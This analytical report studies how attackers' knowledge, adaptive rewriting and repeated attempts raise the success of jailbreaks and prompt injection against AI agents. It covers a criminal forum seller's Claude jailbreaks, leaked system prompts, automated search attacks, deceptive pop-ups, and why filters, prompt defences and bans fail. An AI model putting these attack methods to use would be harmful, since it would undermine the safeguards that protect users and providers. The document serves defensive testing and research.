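The criminal, who used the name Trim, began posting on a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026. (Maor dates the first post to 13 March, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting the same research, gives 31 March.) Trim described six methods for jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus and claimed that one of them worked 90% of the time. He also listed other models to use when Claude refused.

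On 21 June Trim returned with a product, an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combined 14 conventional tools with two AI models, one of them Claude Opus 4.8. Trim said he had adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt for use with Opus.

Neither Maor nor Infosecurity Magazine reports an independent test of the jailbreaks or the scanner, and a seller has good reason to exaggerate. The case is decent evidence that criminals collect and share knowledge about particular models. It doesn't show how much the leaked prompt helped, or even that the prompt was genuine.

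MITRE ATLAS, citing work by the security company Sysdig, also describes attackers who steal cloud credentials and then check which AI models the accounts can reach. ATLAS labels this reconnaissance "Realized", but the attackers are looking for models to use or resell, so their behaviour reveals little about how someone would prepare to break an agent's safeguards.

### Does a leaked system prompt matter?

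Maor considers the leak hugely important. He argues that attackers who know the exact wording of a model's rules can word their prompts to get around each clause instead of probing blindly. Anthropic, by contrast, says that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt are not cybersecurity risks, that it does not intend to prevent them, and that it publishes its system prompts anyway.

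Trim's scanner is weak support for Maor's argument. By his own account, Trim adapted text from Fable 5's leaked prompt into instructions for a different model, Opus 4.8. That is different from using the prompt to find gaps in Fable 5's rules.

Maor also calls the system prompt the primary mechanism for telling Fable 5 what it must never do. Anthropic's description of its safeguards instead covers classifiers, access controls, safety training and monitoring. If a separate classifier blocks requests for malware, an attacker who has read the system prompt still doesn't know exactly which requests it blocks. Anthropic has an interest in playing down leaks, but the details it gives about its classifiers make its position plausible.

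Keeping a system prompt secret would be hard. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, released what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt shortly after the model came out. He did the same for Fable 5.1 within hours of its release on 1 September 2026, according to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*. That text was more than 270,000 characters long.

Anthropic's argument is convincing for a public chatbot whose developer publishes the prompt, but it doesn't apply to the company's email agent. That agent's instructions might include the name of the folder where contracts are kept or a rule to trust messages from a particular supplier. An attacker who read them would know what to ask for and whom to impersonate. The agent's other safeguards might still stop the attack, and only experiments can show how much reading the instructions would raise the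 success rate.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating the danger of jailbreaks gives a higher score to techniques that attackers can obtain easily, and full marks to those already public. If Trim's claims were true, he was giving away six working jailbreaks, which are more useful to an attacker than a list of the rules they break.

### Why successful preparation is seldom seen

One seller's claims and a set of catalogue labels cannot show how many attackers prepare. A shortage of known cases would not show that few attackers prepare, because good preparation is hard to detect.

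An attacker who reads a company's engineering blog looks like any other visitor. One who buys the same email agent the company uses and practises on a private mailbox leaves nothing in the company's logs. The agent's vendor might notice, but an attacker who sends hostile invoices to their own account can look much like a customer testing the product. Resellers make detection harder still because, according to MITRE ATLAS, they spread traffic over many accounts and mix harmful requests with ordinary ones. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

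Prepared attackers may also be less likely to get caught during the attack. Suppose that 100 attackers break into email agents and that half of them prepared. If victims detect 60% of the unprepared attackers and 10% of the prepared ones, they will find 30 unprepared attackers and 5 prepared ones. Prepared attackers would then make up only 14% of the known cases, despite being half of all the attackers. These detection rates are invented, but preparation will look rarer than it is whenever victims detect prepared attackers less often than unprepared ones.

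Investigators who catch a prepared attacker may find only the final email and no record of the drafts. Trim's methods are public because he posted them, to earn the forum's trust, he said. A thief trying to steal the company's contracts would have no reason to publish his methods.

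## How much does knowing the target raise an attacker's success?

Incident records can't show what reconnaissance is worth, because investigators seldom learn what an attacker knew. An experiment can. The experimenter attacks the same system twice with the same skill, tools and number of attempts, and changes only what the attacker knows. In the notation introduced earlier, the value of having knowledge k₁ instead of k₀ is

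P(S, a, k₁, t, n) − P(S, a, k₀, t, n)

Few researchers seem to have compared attackers who know their target with attackers who don't, and most of those comparisons were side checks in papers about something else. The average differences in success rate range from about zero to 50 percentage points, and an attacker with a wrong belief about the target can do worse than one with no belief.

### Names, right and wrong

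*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking agents that many later papers use to test prompt injection. Its main attack plants a message in the data an agent reads. The message is written as if it came from the user, addresses the model by name and asks it to do another task first, so the attacker needs to know both the user's name and the model's. To measure how much knowing these names helps, Debenedetti and colleagues replaced each one with a neutral phrase or a wrong name and ran every version against GPT-4o. The suite has 629 cases, each pairing one user task with one attacker goal.

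The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neutral phrases and 47.7% with the correct names for both the user and the model. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the 1.9-point gain may be due to chance. Success fell to 23.2% with the wrong user name and 23.7% with the wrong model name, and these drops are far too large to be due to chance.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a banking agent, with attacks meant to make it email out personal data it had seen while working. The neutral version succeeded 12.69% of the time and the version with both names correct 16.79%. That is an increase of 4.1 percentage points (the paper writes 4.1%), or about a third more successes. Getting either name wrong lowered success to 11.1%.

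Those decimals suggest more precision than the experiment supports. The paper gives no sample size for this comparison, but its main banking tests pair 16 user tasks with four attacker goals, for 64 cases. If the comparison used the same 64, the gain from knowing both names is about three cases and the loss from a wrong name is one. Elsewhere in the paper, what looks like the same attack succeeds against undefended GPT-4o in only 7.8% of cases. The paper also lists "Sam" as the correct user name, while the system prompt in its appendix calls the user Emma Johnson, though the names in the comparison may only be placeholders. On this evidence, names might not affect the attack's success against the banking agent at all.

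The larger experiment leaves little doubt that a wrong name can make an attack less likely to succeed. This is probably because the message is written as a request from the agent's own user, and a wrong name conflicts with other information in the model's context, which marks the message as forged or meant for someone else. A neutral phrase contains nothing to check and so raises little suspicion, which means a correct name would have little advantage over it.

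An attacker who is unsure of a name has to weigh these outcomes. If a guess is right with probability q, using it beats neutral wording only when

q × P(right name) + (1 − q) × P(wrong name) > P(neutral wording)

For the user's name alone, Debenedetti and colleagues report success rates of 46.1% when the name is right, 23.2% when it is wrong and 45.8% with neutral wording. At those rates, using a name beats neutral wording only if the attacker is more than 98.7% sure of it. Alizadeh and colleagues' rates put the threshold at only 34%, but that figure is based on a handful of cases. An attacker who emails a company's agent using a model name from last year's press release may do worse than one who never looked it up. Part of the value of reconnaissance therefore comes from checking facts the attacker already suspects are true.

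Both experiments are dated because they used GPT-4o and attacks with fixed wording. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The experiments also cover only the crudest use of a model's name. Neither measures what an attacker gains by using the name to find published attacks or a copy of the model to practise on.

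### The system prompt

Maor and Anthropic disagree about whether a leaked system prompt helps attackers. The most direct evidence comes from *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated five commercial coding assistants, including Cursor and Copilot, from leaked copies of their internal prompts (the system prompt and tool definitions), and ran them on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A program then wrote hostile text for the description of one extra tool. An attack succeeded if the agent ran a harmful command, whatever the user had asked for. Each assistant faced 100 cases, covering ten commands with ten user requests each.

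The program succeeded in 20% of cases on average without access to the internal prompt, in 70% with the exact prompt, and in 71% with a related version that anyone could find online. An approximate copy was therefore about as useful as the real prompt. A developer who rewrites a leaked prompt may gain little if the new version resembles the old.

The gains varied widely around the average. The exact prompt raised success from 6% to 93% against the simulated Cursor and from 1% to 73% against Trae, but only from 61% to 71% against Cline. Someone who tested only Cline would have concluded that the prompt made little difference.

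These results support Maor's argument more than the criminal seller's claims did, but Maor was writing about jailbreaks, while Xie and colleagues studied indirect injection. Their attacker can add a tool to the victim's agent, which is a much stronger position than being able to send it an email. The attack also has to work without the attacker knowing what the user will ask, which may make other knowledge of the target more valuable.

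A version of the attack developed with the full prompt and more practice succeeded 87% of the time in simulation and 50% against the real products. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to undisclosed defences that the simulation lacked and to other differences between the simulation and the products. They did not test an uninformed version on the real products, so it is unknown how much knowing the prompt contributed to the 50%.

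Knowing the prompt raised success by about 50 points, while knowing the names raised it by at most four. Much of that gap probably reflects what each attacker could do with the information. Xie and colleagues' program read the prompt, identified the rules that blocked its attack and rewrote its text to get around them. The other attacker only inserted the names into an otherwise fixed message, and information that changes an attack so little can't help much.

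This affects how to interpret results from the Arena, where Gray Swan withheld the models' names and the full definitions of their tools. Being unable to address the models by name probably hindered entrants little. The missing definitions may have hindered them more, but Xie and colleagues always supplied or withheld the tools and the instructions together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped.

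### The target's reasoning and a store of past attacks

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI attackers against agents in 100 simulated scenarios. They switched off Google's filters around the Gemini models and asked the attackers to trigger an unrelated action, which did not have to be harmful. They counted a scenario as broken if any of the first 150 queries worked, so the success rates are per scenario, not per attempt.

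One comparison measured how much it helps an attacker to see the target's reasoning, which many models write before they answer and developers often hide. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, access to the reasoning raised the success rate from 89% to 91% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 30% to 32% against 3.7 Flash, from 27% to 39% against 3.8 Flash, and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. A difference of two scenarios in 100 could easily be luck, but success rose against all four targets.

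The result for Argon matters most for interpreting tests in which no attack succeeds. With the reasoning hidden, the attacker failed in all 100 scenarios, which would normally put the true success rate below 3% at 95% confidence. With the reasoning visible, the same attacker succeeded in eight. The 3% limit was valid only for attackers who could not see the reasoning.

Kurakin and colleagues also gave their attackers a store of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the store raised the success rate of the weaker attacker (another copy of 3.8 Flash) from 9% to 27%, while the stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, went from 65% to 66%. Most likely, the stronger model can work out such strategies for itself. With 100 scenarios, though, its true gain could be ten points or more, so the contrast between the two attackers is only suggestive.

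If it holds, published jailbreaks help novices more than experts, and a test that gives its entrants known attacks will narrow the differences in skill between them. How much knowledge k raises success would then depend on skill a, so we couldn't measure how much a fact raises one attacker's success rate and add that amount to another's.

The store holds lessons from the target's predecessor. When the attackers instead started with an empty store and added to it whenever they broke a scenario on the current target, the weaker one reached 39% and the stronger one 95%, each 30 points higher than with a store that stayed empty. Some of that gain comes from attacking the same target repeatedly, but the stronger attacker gained far more from lessons learned on the target itself than from those learned on its predecessor.

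| Knowledge | Study and target | Sample | Success without it | Success with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct user and model names | Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o | 629 cases | 45.8% | 47.7% | +1.9 |
| Correct user name only | Same | 629 cases | 45.8% | 46.1% | +0.3 |
| Correct model name only | Same | 629 cases | 45.8% | 44.8% | −1.0 |
| Wrong user name | Same | 629 cases | 45.8% | 23.2% | −22.6 |
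| Wrong model name | Same | 629 cases | 45.8% | 23.7% | −22.1 |
| Correct user and model names | Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o | Not stated, perhaps 64 | 12.69% | 16.79% | +4.1 |
| Correct user name only | Same | Same | 12.69% | 15.8% | +3.1 |
| Correct model name only | Same | Same | 12.69% | 14.25% | +1.6 |
| Wrong user name or wrong model name | Same | Same | 12.69% | 11.1% | −1.6 |
| Exact internal prompt | Xie and colleagues, five simulated coding agents | 100 cases per agent | 20% | 70% | +50 |
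| Related public prompt | Same | 100 cases per agent | 20% | 71% | +51 |
| Target's reasoning | Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 scenarios, up to 150 queries each | 89% | 91% | +2 |
| Target's reasoning | Same, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same | 30% | 32% | +2 |
| Target's reasoning | Same, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 27% | 39% | +12 |
| Target's reasoning | Same, Gemini 4 Argon | Same | 0% | 8% | +8 |
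| Store of strategies, weaker attacker | Same, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 9% | 27% | +18 |
| Store of strategies, stronger attacker | Same, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | 65% | 66% | +1 |

### Knowledge without a measured value

No published experiment seems to isolate the value of knowing which filter a system uses, what permissions a company has granted, which folders the agent reads or when its users make particular requests. The only figure for knowing the tools measures it together with knowing the system prompt. The figures for models and users cover only knowing their names. All the attackers in the table are fixed texts or programs, so the value of the same facts to a human expert is unknown.

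Filters are the most surprising gap in the evidence, because many papers test attackers who know the defence. However, these attackers usually get some other advantage as well. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares two attackers who plant deceptive pop-ups on web pages. One doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed page. The other knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, and can revise the page over up to ten rounds of feedback. The second attacker succeeds about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences, but the effect of the knowledge can't be separated from the effect of the feedback.

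The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning papers use it for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by trying it repeatedly. The paper suggests calling the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) separately tests knowledge of the defence and feedback from the system, in 100 cases on a medical question-answering system. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases, while attacks that a program rewrote up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27–35%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of rewriting, because the rewritten attacks were also stronger with the defence off (54–84% against 19–52%). But the defence also stopped a smaller share of the rewritten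 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (46–60%, against 71–84% of the informed ones). This hints that feedback helped attackers more than a description of the defence did, though the attacks also differed in other ways.

### What should a tester assume the attacker knows?

A standard principle in cryptography, from the nineteenth-century linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak and are slow and expensive to replace, while keys are quick and easy to change.

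Several recent papers on prompt injection consider attackers who know about the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows all its technical details except secret credentials. In the tests for *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacking program receives a written description of the defence and a summary of what the defence blocked. According to that paper, fixed collections of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

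Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, assume that attackers know nothing about the model, the system prompt or the defence, since most developers don't publish such details. They make an exception for attacks that need the model's internals. They call attacks that need detailed knowledge of the system "highly impractical".

This assumption is plausible for an agent that a company built itself and never described in public, but much less so for widely used products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions), which found 92.2% vulnerable to attempts to extract the system prompt. Xie and colleagues' results weaken the assumption further, because their attacker did just as well with an approximate copy.

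Chen and colleagues' own defence labels each line of text and has the model cite the label of the instruction it is following. A filter then discards any answer that cites the wrong label. Against indirect attacks that took no account of the labels, the defence kept the attack success rate at or below 7% on three small models. In the original design, however, the correct label never changes, and Chen and colleagues concede that the defence may fail if an attacker learns that label. Their remedy is to pick the label at random for each interaction.

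That remedy applies Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker may now know the whole scheme except for one value, which works as a key and so has to be hard to guess. Suppose there are 1,000 possible labels. An attacker who sends 100 emails and guesses a label in each then has about a 10% chance of being right at least once.

The two assumptions answer different questions. Giving the attacker full knowledge shows whether a defence is sound, meaning whether it still works once its design is out. Giving the attacker only what real attackers have shows how often it will fail in use. That second quantity is an average over everyone who attacks:

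expected success rate = Σ w(k) × P(S, a, k, t, n)

Here w(k) is the share of attacks that come from people with knowledge k, and the sum runs over every level of knowledge. Using Xie and colleagues' averages, if one attack in ten comes from somebody with a copy of the prompt, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 71%, or about 25%. If nine in ten do, it is about 66%. A fully informed tester would report 71% and an uninformed one 20%, but forecasting the actual rate also requires an estimate of the shares.

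A developer choosing which defence to build should use the 71%, because a defence that works only while nobody understands it can fail for every customer on the day its design leaks. An insurer pricing next year's losses needs the weighted average, and would overcharge if it assumed that every crude hostile email came from an expert who had read the system prompt. But a leak can move w(k) from one in ten to nine in ten within hours, so a forecast that relies on secrecy may become wrong without warning.

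A good cipher withstands every practical attack by someone who lacks the key, but entrants in the Arena broke all 13 models without knowing which ones they were attacking. So even a test that gives the attacker full knowledge can only measure how often an AI agent fails.

A test can serve both purposes if it reports the results separately. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, excludes attackers with access to the model's weights from its threat model but still reports how often their attacks succeed. One such attack succeeds 5.8% of the time against the new training method and 8.7% against the older one. Another succeeds 10.6% of the time against the new method and 9.7% against the older one. Readers concerned about stolen weights can use these figures, and others can ignore them.

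The difficult part for the company with the email agent is deciding what counts as a key. A random label or a password counts because the company can replace it. The name of the contracts folder and the identity of the supplier whose mail the agent trusts do not count, because former employees know both and changing them would disrupt the business. A tester checking whether the agent's defences are sound should therefore have both from the start.

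## What changes when attackers can adapt, use tools and keep trying?

A test can give the attacker all the right facts and still be too easy to pass. If the company runs 200 hostile emails from last year against its email agent and all of them fail, it has learned only how the agent handles those 200 emails. A real attacker would rewrite the failed emails and send them again, perhaps using a program to do the rewriting. That attacker has better tools t and more attempts n, and each attempt builds on the ones before.

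### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

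Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that screen text for signs of an attack. The last two depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the calls as the result of an injection.

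Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change of wording will shift its output. An attacker with less access can only send inputs and see the numerical scores the model gives to possible outputs. An attacker with the least access sees only the finished text. At every level, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.

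The automated attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In the search attack, one language model writes new versions after reading earlier attempts and the target's responses, and another scores them from 1 to 10. This attack can query the target up to 800 times per scenario. A second method, reinforcement learning, also retrains the attacking model on its own results. That model is given the methods section of the paper describing the defence at the start.

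Two of the prompting defences are Spotlighting, which adds markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded in over 95% of scenarios. But the 1% comes from a model specially trained to resist injection, and the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model even without Spotlighting. The results for two of the four models show that the 95% doesn't hold for every model either.

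| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
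| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Each search figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked.

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a company that relied on it would have seen no difference between the eight set-ups. The search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the set-up. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, cut its success rate from 75% to 47% over about 80 scenarios, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other models they tested better than GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. That may be right, but an attacker limited to 800 queries would still have succeeded much less often with Spotlighting in place.

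The MELON paper also provides a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. On the open model Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker was not told about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The attacker could learn by trial and error in both cases, so full knowledge added 19 percentage points to what feedback alone achieved.

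The 12 defences don't represent everything a company could buy. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Such designs suit only some tasks. For example, an email agent that must decide what to do after reading each message can't fix its whole plan beforehand.

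### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They broke every challenge, and succeeded 265 times against the Spotlighting defence and 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching, another defence.

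To earn points, an entrant had to hijack the agent and still let it finish the user's task. The counts of 265 and 178 include every submission that achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent finished the user's task, which is also how Nasr and colleagues scored the programs. The counts still aren't comparable with the 95%, because each comes from a single scenario run on several models and the paper doesn't report how many submissions produced it.

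The success rates per submission are more informative. With Spotlighting on, 43.7% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini. Without Spotlighting, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 28.8%. The defence seems unlikely to have weakened the model by that much. Entrants faced the same task in both versions, so they may have reused attacks that had already worked without the defence.

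People and the search attack both tried 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one (100%), while the search attack succeeded in 69%. But this comparison treats hundreds of people as a single attacker. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A company worried about one capable attacker would learn more from the 75% than from the 100%, although the three people did not put the same effort into every scenario.

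The choice of attack program also matters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a method that uses the target model's weights with one that only rewrites text and reads the responses. Against a small open model, the weight-based method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the rewriting method 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the weight-based method's lower success, despite its greater access, to its instability at practical computing budgets. The rewriting method worked better with a stronger model as the attacker, unless that model's safety training made it refuse to write attacks.

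Against GPT-5, the rewriting method succeeded about 5% of the time, but Hofer and colleagues also report a 30% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can't give more than a 20% chance, so the two figures presumably don't count the same attempts. By either figure, GPT-5 was much harder to hijack than the small models. A tester who gets a low success rate from an automated attack should still check how good the attacking program was, because a poor one can make any agent look safe.

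### Adapted attacks and new ones

Comparing an old fixed attack with a new adaptive one mixes the effect of adaptation with the effect of using a newer attack. Zhang and colleagues helped separate the two in their tests of deceptive pop-ups by comparing fixed pages with pages the attacker could rewrite for up to ten rounds.

Averaged over all the defences, the fixed pages led agents that read both a page's code and its image to complete the harmful action in about 81% of runs, and the adapted pages did so in 92%. For agents that see only the image, the figures were about 78% and 92%. The gains were modest because most of the defences barely hindered the fixed pages, which, without any defence, succeeded 89% of the time against the first kind of agent and 92% against the second.

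Adaptation made a large difference where a defence had been partly effective against fixed pages. With SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of injection, fixed pages succeeded 16% of the time against the first kind of agent and 24% against the second. Adapted pages succeeded 81% and 78% of the time. SnapGuard did far better than the other defences against fixed pages, so a buyer comparing those results would have chosen it and got much less protection than expected against an attacker who rewrites the pages.

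Results for another detector, WARD-2B, point to a different problem, which is that a new attack can defeat a detector before the attacker has received any feedback from it. WARD-2B cut the rate of completed attacks to 0% on an older collection of pop-ups that openly state the harmful instruction. But Zhang and colleagues' fixed pages, which hide their purpose behind an ordinary-looking request, succeeded against it in 87% and 92% of runs on the two kinds of agent. Adaptation raised those rates by only about five points.

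A collection of fixed attacks can therefore mislead because it is old, even if no attacker adapts. Updating the collection fixes only that problem. SnapGuard's results show why a test also needs an attacker who responds to the defence. The percentages may not carry over to leading products, since the agents in these tests ran on a small open model.

### Hundreds of rounds

Ten rounds is short compared with the campaigns in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), where an automated attacker had up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. The target was a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, such as a database access code. After every round, the attacker reworked its five best attempts and tried some strategies it had rarely or never used. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and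 which the paper recommends.

A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.3 points for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for other text from the prompt. In the first 25 rounds, none of the defences let through an answer scoring 0.9 or more. Deep and colleagues then continued each campaign until an answer reached 0.9 or the campaign reached its limit of 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round in which it failed | Attacks by then |
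|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 | about 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 | about 490 |
| Marking the user's input as data | 84 | about 840 |
| Ranking the prompt above the user's input | 247 | about 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 | about 2,770 |
| Blocking answers that contain text from the prompt | Never | 5,000 |

A 25-round test would have missed all five failures. Over 25 rounds, the defence that lasted longest leaked something in one of 250 attacks, with a top score of 0.05, but by round 277 its top score was 0.95.

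Deep and colleagues describe a long period of probing followed by a sudden breakthrough. The attacker could have been learning, but a tiny, constant chance of success per attack would also tend to produce a long stretch with nothing serious and then a full leak. The paper reports only one campaign for each of the five defences that failed, so the order in which they failed may be partly luck. If the chance per round was constant and the average campaign lasted 277 rounds, about one in five campaigns would end before round 62 and about one in six would last beyond round 500.

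The conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs a qualification. Deep and colleagues tested all the defences together except the block on outgoing text. Each of these layers had failed on its own within 2,770 attacks, but when they were combined, no answer revealed a complete secret in 5,000 attacks. The highest score was 0.10, below what an answer containing even one of the three secrets would receive.

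The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. The filter blocks any answer that contains exact text from the prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only if the answer contains such text. An answer that gets past the filter will therefore almost always be scored as clean. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret given away in encoded or respelled form could escape both checks.

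The attacker also used these scores to choose which attempts to develop, so nothing steered it toward disguised leaks. A person who knew about the filter would try those first. Still, this kind of filter has an advantage over a rule in the prompt, because persuasion can't change how it compares two pieces of text. The safest option is to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether, which the paper also recommends.

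Among models without any of these defences, the number of rounds an attack needed varied widely. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, with all three secrets in one answer. Each model faced a copy of itself as the attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

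### From a success rate to one attacker's chance

Testers seldom run campaigns this long, and extrapolating from a short test with the earlier formula for independent attempts can overstate the effect of persistence. At a success rate of 0.5%, the formula gives 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In the Arena results for Claude Opus 4.5, entrants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 behaviours, or roughly 324 per behaviour, and 0.5% succeeded. The formula predicts that entrants would break 80% of the behaviours, or about 30. Dziemian and colleagues report that entrants broke 13, or 35%.

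Much of the gap probably comes from differences in difficulty between behaviours. About 60 attempts succeeded, all on 13 of the 37 behaviours. If every behaviour received equal attention, those 13 received about 4,200 attempts, which gives a success rate of 1.4%, and the other 24 received almost 7,800 attempts without a success. At 1.4%, an attacker has a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. For a typical behaviour in the other group, the chance may be close to zero. The pooled rate gives 39%, which is far from the truth for both groups.

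Effort was also uneven, because entrants could choose which models and scenarios to attack. Suppose every behaviour had the same 0.5% success rate, but half of them received 600 attempts and half received 48. The average would still be 324 attempts, but by the same formula entrants would break 95% of the first half and 21% of the second, or 58% overall. Most of the extra attempts on popular behaviours add little to the total, because a behaviour counts as broken only once. Uneven effort on this scale would explain about half of the gap between 80% and 35%.

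A better formula gives each behaviour i its own success rate pᵢ and its own number of attempts nᵢ. For m behaviours, the expected share broken is

(1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ]

and no single average rate contains enough information to calculate it. Attempts may also depend on one another. Entrants who find a working attack tend to try small variations, so 60 successes may represent far fewer separate ideas, and failures by people repeating the same bad idea add little to what one failure shows.

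Targets also ranged from easy to hard in the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, where effort was much more even. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the attack broke 75% of scenarios, and half of those successes came within about 58 queries. If every scenario had been equally difficult, that pace would have broken almost all of them within 800 queries, but a quarter remained unbroken. Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. They suspect that restarting several times would work better than continuing, because results varied a lot between runs.

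How much persistence helps therefore depends on the target and the attacker. A few dozen attempts may be enough to break an easy target, but against a hard one, the thousandth variation on a failed idea may add almost nothing until the attacker changes approach. When targets differ in difficulty and each receives the same number of attempts, the simple formula overstates the average chance of a break. It can still understate the chance for one attacker who has picked an easy target or brings a polished attack. Estimating one attacker's chance of success from a pooled success rate requires knowing the target, the attacker's skill and how the attacker uses the attempts.

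### Detection, bans and patches

In the long campaign by Deep and colleagues, the attacker could send thousands of hostile messages and the chatbot would keep answering. Most tests leave out the defenses of a live service, which can detect such an attacker, close the account and fix the weakness.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability d. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

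P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and there are no bans, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If one failed attempt in 20 leads to a ban, that chance falls to 9%. With ten accounts, it rises to 62% if the chances on each account are independent. The criminal seller Trim claimed to have paid $4 for access to Claude, and at that price ten accounts would cost $40. The ban rate is invented, and there seem to be no public figures on how many attempts real attackers get before a provider stops them.

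The speed of the attacks in these studies suggests how much bans could help. Cutting off an attacker after 20 queries would have prevented all five failures that Deep and colleagues recorded, unless the attacker came back with new accounts. The same ban would have come too late in many of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, where half of the successes came within 14 queries. On GPT-5 Mini with the same defence, the search needed about 74 queries to reach half of its successes, and it eventually broke only 47% of scenarios. Bans therefore help most when the model is already fairly resistant, because attackers then need more attempts and a ban cuts those off.

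A provider can't simply ban everyone who looks suspicious, because strict defenses also block legitimate work, and a company that loses too much of it will soon loosen the settings. Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, a guard that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, on harmless web pages. It raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with one kind of agent and 5 of 60 with the other. Nasr and colleagues found that adding the Protect AI filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard lowered it only to 72%, but also did little to stop the search attack.

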